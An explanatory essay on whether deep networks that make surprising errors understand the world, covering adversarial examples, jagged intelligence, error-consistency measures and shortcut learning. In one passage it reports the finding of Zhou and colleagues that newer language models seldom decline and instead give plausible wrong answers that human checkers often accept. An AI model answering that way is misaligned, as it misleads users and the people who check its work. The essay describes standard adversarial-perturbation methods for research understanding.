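# Whether deep networks that make unexpected mistakes understand the world, and what those mistakes show about what they have learned

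## Deep networks, their mistakes and the question of understanding

A deep network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. An automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the program until its outputs fit the examples. Engineers do not write the rules by which it tells a cat from a dog or continues a sentence. Chatbots, image classifiers and programs that predict how proteins fold all work this way. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such a program understands anything, and much of the argument starts from its mistakes, which are often unexpected.

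Deep networks had a major success on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had got Anthropic's AI models to produce. Aaronson (2026) reported it the same day in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the models over a period of months.

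In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Several models from different companies got these wrong. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the main score is how often a model answers all four variants correctly on all four tries. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Anthropic's best, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

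The contrast is real but a little unfair to the models. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the scores do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the base questions right, even after the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three in four people could solve. The exam also requires a model to be right every time, whereas a model searching for a proof needs to succeed only once. Lean rejects faulty steps, so a mistake on the way to a proof does little more than waste time, but nothing similar checks a model's count of mugs. When Kelly and colleagues required only one right answer in sixteen, every model scored above 98%.

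Even so, it is odd that the same kind of system can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and also miscount mugs. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence". To see why someone might take it as a sign that these systems lack understanding, one has to know what training does and what it does not determine.

### How a network learns

A network takes numbers in and gives numbers out. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses the example of a small picture, 28 pixels by 28, which reaches the network as a list of 784 values and comes out as a probability that the picture shows a cat. In between lie the layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of *weights*, adds some constants, and puts the results through a simple non-linear function:

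$$x_j = \sigma(W_j x_{j-1} + b_j)$$

Here $x_{j-1}$ is the previous layer's output, $W_j$ holds the weights and $b_j$ the constants. The most common choice of $\sigma$ turns every negative number into zero and leaves the others unchanged. This step lets a deep stack of layers approximate extremely complicated functions, because without it any stack would be equivalent to a single multiplication.

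At first the weights are random and the outputs are useless. The engineers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how far an output is from the correct answer. For every weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times with more examples. The goal of training is to find a $\theta$, which stands for all the weights and constants together, that makes the loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ small on average, where $x$ is an input from the training data and $y$ is its correct answer.

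For a language model, the correct answer is the next word of a text (strictly, the next *token*, which may be a piece of a word). The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the word that came next. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, gives a small example using the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. He writes each solved game as a "sentence" in a language of 17 symbols. The sentence has sixteen symbols for the starting board, then one for each tile that moves, then a full stop. A model that predicts the next symbol therefore predicts the next move, although nobody has given it the rules of the game. Developers of today's chatbots add further rounds of training that reward good answers, and these rounds also adjust weights to improve a score.

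### Generalisation and distribution shift

A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a big enough network can simply memorise them. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on data with random labels. The networks fitted the labels perfectly, though there was no pattern in them and they could only be memorised. Yet networks of the same kind, trained on real labels, also did well on new examples, so being able to memorise everything had not stopped them from learning something more general.

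Engineers hold back some *test data* from training to measure *generalisation*, the ability to make good predictions on unseen data. The test data normally come from the same source as the training data, so a high score doesn't guarantee good predictions after a *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the training data and the data the network is later used on. For example, a network trained on daytime photographs might be used on photographs taken at night. Many of the errors that people find most baffling occur after such a shift.

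### Features and representations

A *feature* is a measurable property of the input that a network computes and uses to produce its output, whether or not people have a word for it. Pointed ears could be a feature, and so could a weighted sum of the brightness of four hundred scattered pixels. A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity that encodes an input in a network. For one photograph and one layer, it is the list of all the values the layer produces.

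In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether each unit in a layer (each entry in that list) stands for one feature. They used a network that classified handwritten digits and picked out the images that drove a single unit to its highest values. These images had something in common, such as a rounded lower stroke. But when they did the same with a random mixture of units, the images resembled one another just as much. They concluded that the information lies in the whole space of activity rather than in single units. So nobody can identify a network's features by going through its units one at a time.

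The training objective doesn't require a network to use the features that people use. The loss depends only on the output, so two networks that give identical answers on the training examples get identical losses, even if one relies on ears and whiskers and the other on a statistical property of the pixels that no person has ever noticed. Human categories enter through the choice of data and the labels, but training then reinforces whatever features reduce the loss.

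But the objective does not rule out learning the features people use, either. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) mentions studies in which neuroscientists compared the layers of image networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and found similar kinds of features at comparable depths. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given network has learned the features people use.

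### The panda and the gibbon

The same paper by Szegedy and colleagues contains the result that did most to start the argument. They tested the seemingly obvious assumption that a network that recognises a photograph should also recognise an imperceptibly different copy, since a tiny change to the pixels cannot turn one kind of object into another. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they used an optimisation procedure to search for a small change $r$ that would make the network give the label $l$ to $x + r$. They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" after alterations that people could barely see, if at all. They named these altered inputs *adversarial examples*.

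Random noise harms a network's accuracy much less than small changes chosen to fool it. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. It got none right when the changes were far smaller but deliberately chosen. Examples made for one network also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models. Some even fooled networks trained on entirely different images, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to an accident of one training run.

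A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a much faster recipe. Training already involves calculating how the loss changes with each weight. The same calculation also yields how the loss changes with each pixel, so an attacker can leave the weights alone and shift every pixel by a tiny fixed amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction makes the loss worse:

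$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The change to each pixel is negligible, but an image has a great many pixels, and the effects add up. In the best-known demonstration, each pixel in a picture of a panda changed by about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. The picture still looked like a panda to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

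Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They said these systems have built a "Potemkin village", a facade that looks convincing on ordinary data but has nothing behind it.

The rest of their paper is milder than that phrase. It points out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, that deep networks can at least represent functions that resist adversarial examples, and that standard training is not designed to produce this resistance. When the researchers added adversarial examples to the training data, one digit classifier's error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the retrained network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. The weakness has not gone away since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026)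 reports the finding in its title. Researchers separately dispute why adversarial examples exist.

### The barrier of meaning

In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2020) argues that people understand the situations they meet, while even the most advanced AI systems of the day lacked a humanlike grasp of the concepts their makers were trying to teach them. She suggests that this lack "may underlie" the systems' limited reliability. The symptoms she lists include unexpected failures on inputs only slightly different from the training data, and vulnerability to adversarial attacks that don't affect people. The paper reports on a workshop that Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song organised at the Santa Fe Institute in October 2018 for thirty people from AI, psychology, philosophy and other fields. The workshop took its title from the mathematician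 Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning".

Mitchell reports that the organisers asked participants, as an open question, whether adversarial examples are linked to a lack of understanding. The participants shared the intuition that something was missing, but they thought "understanding" was too ill-defined to settle the matter. Instead of defining it, they listed things that go along with understanding in people and animals, such as causal models of objects and the ability to form abstractions and apply them to new situations.

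Mitchell offers a lack of understanding as an explanation of the errors. Many people instead infer a lack of understanding from the errors, which is a weaker argument unless they can rule out other possible causes. Goodfellow and colleagues had already named one, a training objective that did not require resistance to small changes.

### Two reactions and two inferences

This debate draws on a contrast between statistical pattern recognition and understanding. A pattern recognizer finds regularities in its data and extends them to similar cases, whereas a system that understands has some grasp of what the data are about. Freeborn observes that deep networks provoke opposite reactions, often in response to the same system. People wonder how it could possibly succeed at one task without understanding, and how it could fail at another if it understood anything.

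Sceptics give more weight to the failures. They call language models "stochastic parrots", machines that string words together by probability without understanding them, or describe deep learning as curve fitting on a vast scale. Defenders reply that some real understanding best explains what the models can do, especially on tasks they weren't trained for. Aaronson's headline about parrots and the Riemann hypothesis was a joke at the sceptics' expense, though some readers took it literally.

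The curve-fitting description is accurate but incomplete. With the non-linear function described above, a network's output is a surface made of very many flat pieces joined at their edges, and training adjusts that surface to fit the data. But this description applies equally to a network that has memorised its examples and to one that has captured a real regularity behind them. Freeborn thinks that understanding comes in degrees and that deep networks often have a fragmented understanding.

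People who argue from these mistakes that deep networks do not understand the world usually make two separate inferences. The *first inference* is that a network that makes mistakes nobody expected must be using features that people do not use. The *second inference* is that a network that uses such features, or makes errors that people would not make, does not understand the world.

Buckner thinks that adversarial examples may well reveal features that people cannot perceive, and he asks whether some sciences might make progress by relying on those features. A later example from mathematics is a success that seemed strange to an expert. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain optimisation problems. Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist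 who had spent years on the conjecture, as calling the construction at the heart of the proof "alien craziness". The proof came with a Lean certificate, which lets a computer check it, but as far as Aaronson could tell, no person understood it at the time.

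## What makes an error surprising, and whether machines err where people do

The first inference starts from mistakes that nobody expected. An error can be unexpected without being unlike anything a person would do, and the reverse is also true, though people who draw this inference often treat the two as one complaint. A *surprising error* is one that a given observer, knowing what else the system can do, thought unlikely, so identifying one requires asking an observer. A *non-human error* is one that people would rarely or never make on the same task, which can be checked only by giving people that task.

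Early language models often failed to add 20 and 183. Almost any adult can do this sum, so the error was non-human, but it surprised nobody. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) recall that the models failed at addition so regularly that people never used them for it.

A machine's error can also be surprising even when people make similar ones. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* revisits a test in which people or chatbots read some statements and then answer a question about them. Bard and Gemini made mistakes on it, which would surprise anyone who expected such fluent programs to follow plain English. But people had done well only because they could look back at the statements. When the researchers made rereading difficult, people's accuracy fell below that of a range of models. People, Bard and Gemini all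 made more errors on items about reciprocal actions. Two newer models, o1-mini and GPT-5, made no errors.

Surprise also wears off. A network that labelled a panda a gibbon astonished people a decade ago, and any specialist would now expect such a result, even though people still don't make this kind of error.

### Putting a number on surprise

Information theory has a standard measure of surprise. If an observer gave an event the probability $p$ before it happened, the surprise is

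$$S = -\log_2 p$$

and its unit is the bit. An event that the observer thought certain brings no surprise, an event with a probability of one half brings one bit, and every further halving of the probability adds another bit.

Suppose Ana has watched a chatbot solve difficult integrals and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will miscount the letters in a word. If it does, her surprise is $-\log_2 0.05$, or about 4.3 bits. Ben knows that language models receive text as tokens rather than single letters, so he put the chance at 60%, and the same mistake surprises him by only 0.7 bits. If Ana now raises her estimate to 40%, the next miscount will surprise her by 1.3 bits. The chatbot is the same in each case, so an argument based on people's surprise at its mistakes depends partly on what those people expected.

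The observer can be another program, which can predict many of a network's mistakes from the network's own output. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, had a network sort 18,500 photographs into 37 breeds of cat and dog. It got 23% of them wrong. They then trained a simpler program to spot likely mistakes using only the probabilities that the network had assigned to the breeds. The network had misclassified 62% of the photographs that this program flagged. A mistake carries 2.1 bits of surprise for someone who knows only the overall error rate, but a mistake on a flagged photograph carries 0.7 bits for someone who trusts the flag.

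In the same study, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates use the phrase "non-human error" loosely. They apply it whenever the network mistakes a cat for a dog or the reverse, which happened with 1,843 photographs, nearly 10% of the set. For photographs of skin lesions, they apply it to any confusion of benign with malignant, though they admit that people may make some of those errors too. They define these errors by which categories the network confuses, regardless of how people perform. That is reasonable for their aim of catching dangerous mistakes, but it doesn't establish that people wouldn't make the same ones.

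### Where expectations come from

Ana got her 5% by generalising from integrals to letters. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tried to measure how people make such generalisations. They write $b(x \mid f)$ for a person's estimate of the chance that a model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly, and $b(x \mid x', f)$ for the estimate after the person has seen the model answer another question $x'$. Their *human generalization function* is the rule that leads from the observed answer to the new estimate.

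They collected 18,972 examples of it in an online survey. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, read a model's answer to a different question, and then could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, and the survey didn't name any model. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead to a change, and included more of those in the survey.

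People generalised in fairly regular ways. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.81 at predicting which pairs would change people's beliefs, while a baseline using only whether the observed answer was right scored 0.60. Failures affect people's beliefs more than successes do. BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. If a model fails a basic question about colour, people start to doubt its ability in chemistry, but a correct answer does little to raise their confidence in it.

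Models don't always fail where these rules lead people to expect. Respondents who saw Llama-2 70B, one of Meta's models, work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. The model also kept track of the players in a football match as they swapped positions, but failed at a problem with almost the same wording.

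Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. For a single question the score is

$$\ell_\alpha(y, b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is the person's estimate, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight goes to the questions that the model gets wrong. A larger $\alpha$ suits a more cautious user. At $\alpha = 1$ the user relies on the model whenever a correct answer seems more likely than not, and at $\alpha = 99$ only when 99% sure. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight for the least cautious user (0.569) and the worst for the most cautious one (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence.

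The reversal is small, since the top score for the most cautious user was only 0.392, and the calculation used BERT's imitation of the respondents' beliefs. But the logic behind it is sound. A model that could do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, would answer everything that an arithmetic-only model answers and more. But a user who had seen it do multivariable calculus would also give it single-variable problems and get wrong answers, whereas nobody would ask the arithmetic-only model for calculus.

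Zhou and colleagues studied a different source of expectations, people's sense of how hard a question is. They tested 32 models from three families (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) on sums, anagrams, questions about nearby cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people expected to fail it, and calibrated the ratings with a survey. Unscrambling "efe" rates about 18, and adding two numbers of twenty digits or more rates about 99.

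Almost every model's accuracy fell as the questions got harder for people, but the models weren't reliable on easy questions either. No LLaMA model reached 60% even on the simplest ones, and most of GPT-4's gains over its predecessor came on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was GPT-4's almost perfect performance on science questions up to medium difficulty. The newer models also declined to answer far less often and instead gave plausible wrong answers, which people checking them often marked as correct. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused this by adding harder material to the training data and penalising answers that hedge. When models couldn't add, nobody was surprised that they failed at 20 + 183, but Zhou and colleagues describe a user who sees a model add fifty-digit numbers and then fail to add 3913 and 92.

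### Newer models

The models in both of those studies are several generations old, and Zhou and colleagues left out systems that reason at length or use other software. Later tests still find that human difficulty predicts model errors, though often weakly. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compares how hard students and models found more than 3,200 questions in each of two exams. The correlations were 0.32 and 0.33. A correlation of 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for students and models, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

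*The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles and compared the results with three human judgments on each puzzle. The models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. One mid-sized model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 47% of the puzzles where all three human judgments were correct and 18% of those where all three were wrong. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles where all three were wrong. The researchers went through these puzzles by hand and found no single reason for its success.

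Most models also miss some items that most people find easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles in which the solver must find words that meet rules about their letters. More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while the models missed them more than 92% of the time, although the words were plainly in their vocabulary. The models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, but the two agreement figures use different units of comparison, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

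Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions has 19 subcategories with enough data to compare people with models. Human and model accuracy across these had a correlation of −0.64, so the kinds of question that people found harder tended to be easier for models. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Models did badly at counting objects and at reading text in pictures, which people find among the easiest. The exam's bias towards questions that models get wrong also affects this correlation, and the human and model scores come from overlapping but different sets of questions. The correlation is therefore a poor estimate for tasks in general, but it shows how much the order of difficulty can differ between people and models.

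These results suggest that what people find hard is a fair guide to what a model will get wrong within one kind of question, and a much worse guide across kinds. A long sum is harder than a short one for both a person and a language model. But there is no similar reason to expect a model that can do deduction to be able to count mugs, which is the sort of inference Ana made.

Models can't yet supply the missing expectations themselves. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were not reliably better at judging what students find difficult. The models' judgments converged with one another but differed from the students' results. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam, separately from solving them. The ratings identified the very hardest problems, but among the rest they barely predicted whether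 the model would succeed. Adding an irrelevant detail to some of the problems hurt performance most on those the models had rated easy.

### Jagged intelligence

In her 2026 Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell, who reported on the barrier-of-meaning workshop, stresses that the surprising failures come on problems similar to ones the systems solve very well. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple took a school problem about a boy who picks kiwis on three days and added that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The added remark doesn't affect the answer, but every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions.

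Mitchell's account of why this surprises people is consistent with the survey by Vafa and colleagues. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, and exams depend on this. We can learn something about a future lawyer from a good bar exam result partly because nobody taking the exam has memorised a large part of the internet. People assume the same of AI, but Mitchell writes that the assumption does not hold there. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

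Her claim is slightly too strong. Difficulty for people does predict difficulty for models to some extent, as the Dutch puzzles and the German exams show, and some of that predictability probably carries over to neighbouring skills. "Jagged" also describes models by comparison with people. In Kelly and colleagues' data, people often made mistakes in logical deductions that models almost always get right, so people would count as jagged if models were the standard. Mitchell goes further and concludes that whatever world models the systems have are not like ours, but a list of odd failures can't establish that.

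### Error consistency

Comparing average scores is not enough to test whether machines err where people do. Two students who each get 80% on an exam may have missed the same questions or entirely different ones. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, say that matching people's errors image by image is a much stricter requirement for a model than matching their accuracy.

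Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for this, which they call *error consistency*. Two observers, who may be people or machines, classify the same items, and the researcher notes for each item only whether each observer was right. The observed agreement $c_{obs}$ is the share of items that both got right or both got wrong. Good performers will agree on many items by luck alone. If their errors were independent, observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would have an expected agreement of

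$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most that there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

If two observers are each right on 80 items out of 100, their expected agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If they agree on 84 items, then $\kappa = (0.84 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.5$. Each observer made 20 errors, and they share 12 of them, where chance would give 4. A $\kappa$ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than chance would produce, 1 means they fall on exactly the same items, and a negative value means the observers tend to err on different items. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two observers are equally accurate, $\kappa$ is the share of items on which one would have to copy the other, answering independently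 on the rest, to produce the same $\kappa$.

The 2020 study compared people with networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the person chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. In one test, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average $\kappa$ of 0.33 on these pictures. The figure was 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network, and also between people and CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system. It was slightly higher, at 0.08, for people and AlexNet, a network from 2012. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a $\kappa$ of 0.71 with each other. All the networks in the study tended to get the same pictures wrong, more so than people did, and these were mostly different from the pictures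 that people got wrong.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 52 models and 90 people, who made 85,120 judgments. They used 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added noise or reduced contrast. The best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. On 12 of the 17 sets, the more accurate models made errors no more like people's than the less accurate models did. Greater accuracy did go with more human-like errors on the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pictures paired with text from the web, came especially close to people on sketches.

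A network's errors depended more on its training data than on its architecture. Two networks with the same architecture but different training data had much less consistent errors than two with quite different architectures and the same training data. Accuracy has since become even less useful for telling people and machines apart. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced new distortions that were probably absent from the models' training data, and the best models matched or outperformed people on most of them.

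### How to read a low score

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that two systems with the same strategy must make consistent errors, so a $\kappa$ near zero shows that their strategies differ. They didn't claim that consistent errors show a shared strategy. Two sorting programs can return identical lists while working in quite different ways, so a high $\kappa$ wouldn't prove that a network sees as people do.

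The argument from low scores also works only if the errors are systematic. If two people use the same method but slip at random, their errors will overlap no more than by chance. Random slips may well be common on easy tasks. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, a reviewer blamed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers on the person rather than on the question. People presumably recognise objects in broadly similar ways, yet their score with one another is only 0.33, far short of 1, so a network's score means little unless it is compared with theirs.

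Unequal accuracy also limits how high $\kappa$ can be. Suppose a person gets 95% of the pictures right and a network 60%, and the network misses every picture that the person misses. Their errors overlap as much as possible, but $\kappa$ is only 0.15. The limit is higher when the accuracies are closer. In the 2020 test with silhouettes, people averaged 75% and networks 54%, which would allow a $\kappa$ of up to about 0.56. Klein and colleagues point out that in the 2021 data people were closer in accuracy to one another than to the models, so some of the gap would have appeared even if nothing else had differed.

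They also found that the measure is very noisy. With 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for a single comparison is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the whole difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. When they recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals, the gap between people and machines remained, but most of the ranking among models was no longer supported. In Brain-Score, a well-known ranking of networks by how closely they resemble the brain, CLIP was still the best match to human errors, but any of the top ten could have been second.

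A low $\kappa$ that holds up under these checks is good evidence that people and the network differ in some systematic way. The difference might lie in the features they use, the weight they give to the same features, or what each has learned from, and a low $\kappa$ doesn't show which. It also doesn't show that either is better at judging pictures.

### Errors as pictures get harder

Earlier studies often averaged over mild and severe distortions, although a setting that barely affects one kind of picture can ruin another. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 2021 data, grading the distribution shift by how well people performed. They converted each accuracy $a$ into $\log(a/(1-a))$, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. They then measured how far people's average on distorted pictures fell below their average on undistorted ones, in units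 of the normal spread between people on the undistorted ones.

The 65 kinds and degrees of distortion fell into four groups, from those that left pictures about as easy as the originals to those that left people guessing. Xu and colleagues excluded the last group because human errors made by guessing provide no meaningful comparison with a machine's. People tended to get the same mildly difficult pictures wrong, which suggests that something in those pictures misled them. As the pictures got harder, the errors varied more from person to person.

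The type of network that erred most like people depended on how difficult the pictures were. Convolutional networks, an older design, analyze an image by building up from small local patterns, while vision transformers divide it into patches and relate all the patches to one another. Convolutional networks made the more human-like errors on mildly difficult pictures, and transformers did on very difficult ones, where some distortions left convolutional networks' errors with almost no consistency with people's. Models trained on pictures together with language, such as CLIP, matched people's errors relatively well at every level of difficulty. None of the networks agreed with people nearly as much as people agree with one another. The networks in the study date from the early 2020s or before, so the results may not hold for the newest systems.

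### Which way the confusions run

Error consistency ignores what the wrong answer was. If a person calls a picture of a cat a dog and a network calls it an aeroplane, the measure counts that as agreement. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On mildly difficult pictures, several models came close to people on this measure, so some of the things that mislead people also mislead networks.

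*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) looks at the direction of mistakes. For example, an observer might call 30% of cats dogs but only 5% of dogs cats. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of pictures of category $i$ that an observer assigns to category $j$. A pair of categories is lopsided if $C_{ij}$ and $C_{ji}$ differ, and in the example they differ by 0.25. *Breadth* is the proportion of pairs that are lopsided, and *strength* is the average size of the difference in those pairs.

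They applied these measures to about 83,000 human judgments and to a range of networks, using pictures from 16 categories with 12 kinds of distortion. In the table, "specialised" networks were trained on one kind of distortion and "all-noise" networks on a mixture.

| Observers | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks together | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| Specialised networks | 0.503 | 0.030 |
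| All-noise networks | 0.583 | 0.025 |

People have slight biases between many pairs of categories. Networks have fewer but much stronger biases, and a large share of their errors tends to fall into a few categories. Those categories changed from one distortion to another, whereas the ones people favoured stayed much the same. The specialised and all-noise networks, by contrast, had weaker biases than people. Their biases covered somewhat more pairs than those of networks with ordinary training, whose breadth was about 0.45, but still far fewer than people's, so the pattern of their errors still differed from the human one.

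Newer designs showed the same difference. Caglar and colleagues took the models that rank as most human-like on error consistency, including CLIP, and pooled the results for each kind of distortion. The models had a breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people. A network can therefore miss many of the pictures that people miss and still mistake them for different things than people do.

The result for strength is more secure than the one for breadth, because breadth rises with the number of judgments, and one person supplies relatively few, while strength doesn't have this problem. Each person's average strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, while the networks with ordinary training and another group trained from scratch on distorted pictures ranged from 0.121 to 0.154. Nobody has yet collected matching human data for more than 16 categories, so it is unknown whether people's errors would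 stay as evenly spread if they had a thousand labels to choose from, as many image networks do.

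## Cues that work in the training data but miss the point of the task

Comparing a network's errors with people's can show that the network differs from them, but not what it uses to reach its answers. To find that out, researchers change one thing in the input and see whether the output changes. They have often found that a network depended on a *shortcut feature*, which predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about, so it fails when conditions change.

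In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer predicted category, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned where the shapes were, not what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favoured going by shape, which is what most people would have done.

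Their paper sorts features by how far beyond the training data they keep working. The table applies this sorting to an imaginary network that classifies moles in photographs as cancerous or not.

| Kind of feature | Example | Training pictures | New pictures, same clinics | Pictures from other clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | The picture contains skin | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting | The exact pixels of one training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
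| Shortcut | A ruler beside the mole | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended | An irregular border | Works | Works | Works |

A network that relies on a shortcut can still do well on ordinary test data, because those data contain the same coincidences as the training data. Overfitting does show up in such a test, because memorising one picture doesn't help with a new one. Unlike a shortcut cue, random noise has no stable link to the answer, even in the clinics that supplied the pictures.

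Context can also be a good clue. Cows usually stand on grass, and people recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, though Geirhos and colleagues note that losing those surroundings hurts people's recognition much less than it hurts networks'. A dermatologist can reasonably consider a patient's age, because older people get more skin cancer in every clinic, whereas a ruler in the image predicts cancer only where doctors measure the moles that worry them. So whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers wanted and where they plan to use the network.

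### A ruler beside the mole

Suppose that half the photographs show malignant moles and half show benign ones, and that rulers appear in 90% of the malignant photographs and 10% of the benign ones. The rule "a ruler means cancer" is then right for 90% of each group without using any information about skin. It will score about 90% on the test data too. The same rule scores 50% in a clinic that puts a ruler in every picture, because it labels every mole malignant, and 50% in a clinic that never uses rulers, because it misses every cancer.

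A network doesn't have to choose between the ruler and the mole. Let $M$ and $B$ stand for malignant and benign, $L$ for how the mole looks, and $R$ for the presence of a ruler. Rulers are nine times as common in malignant pictures. If doctors' use of rulers doesn't otherwise depend on the look of the mole, the best possible use of the ruler is to multiply the odds by nine:

$$\frac{P(M \mid L, R)}{P(B \mid L, R)} = 9 \times \frac{P(M \mid L)}{P(B \mid L)}$$

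If a mole looks harmless, with odds of four to one that it is benign, a ruler in the picture changes the odds to nine to four that it is malignant, a probability of 69%. A network could have learned a great deal about moles and still get this one wrong in a clinic that puts a ruler in every picture. Its calculation would be right for the training data, where a network that ignored the ruler would have a higher loss.

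### Medical images

Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, observed that their skin classifier seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Rulers had been more common in its training pictures of malignant lesions.

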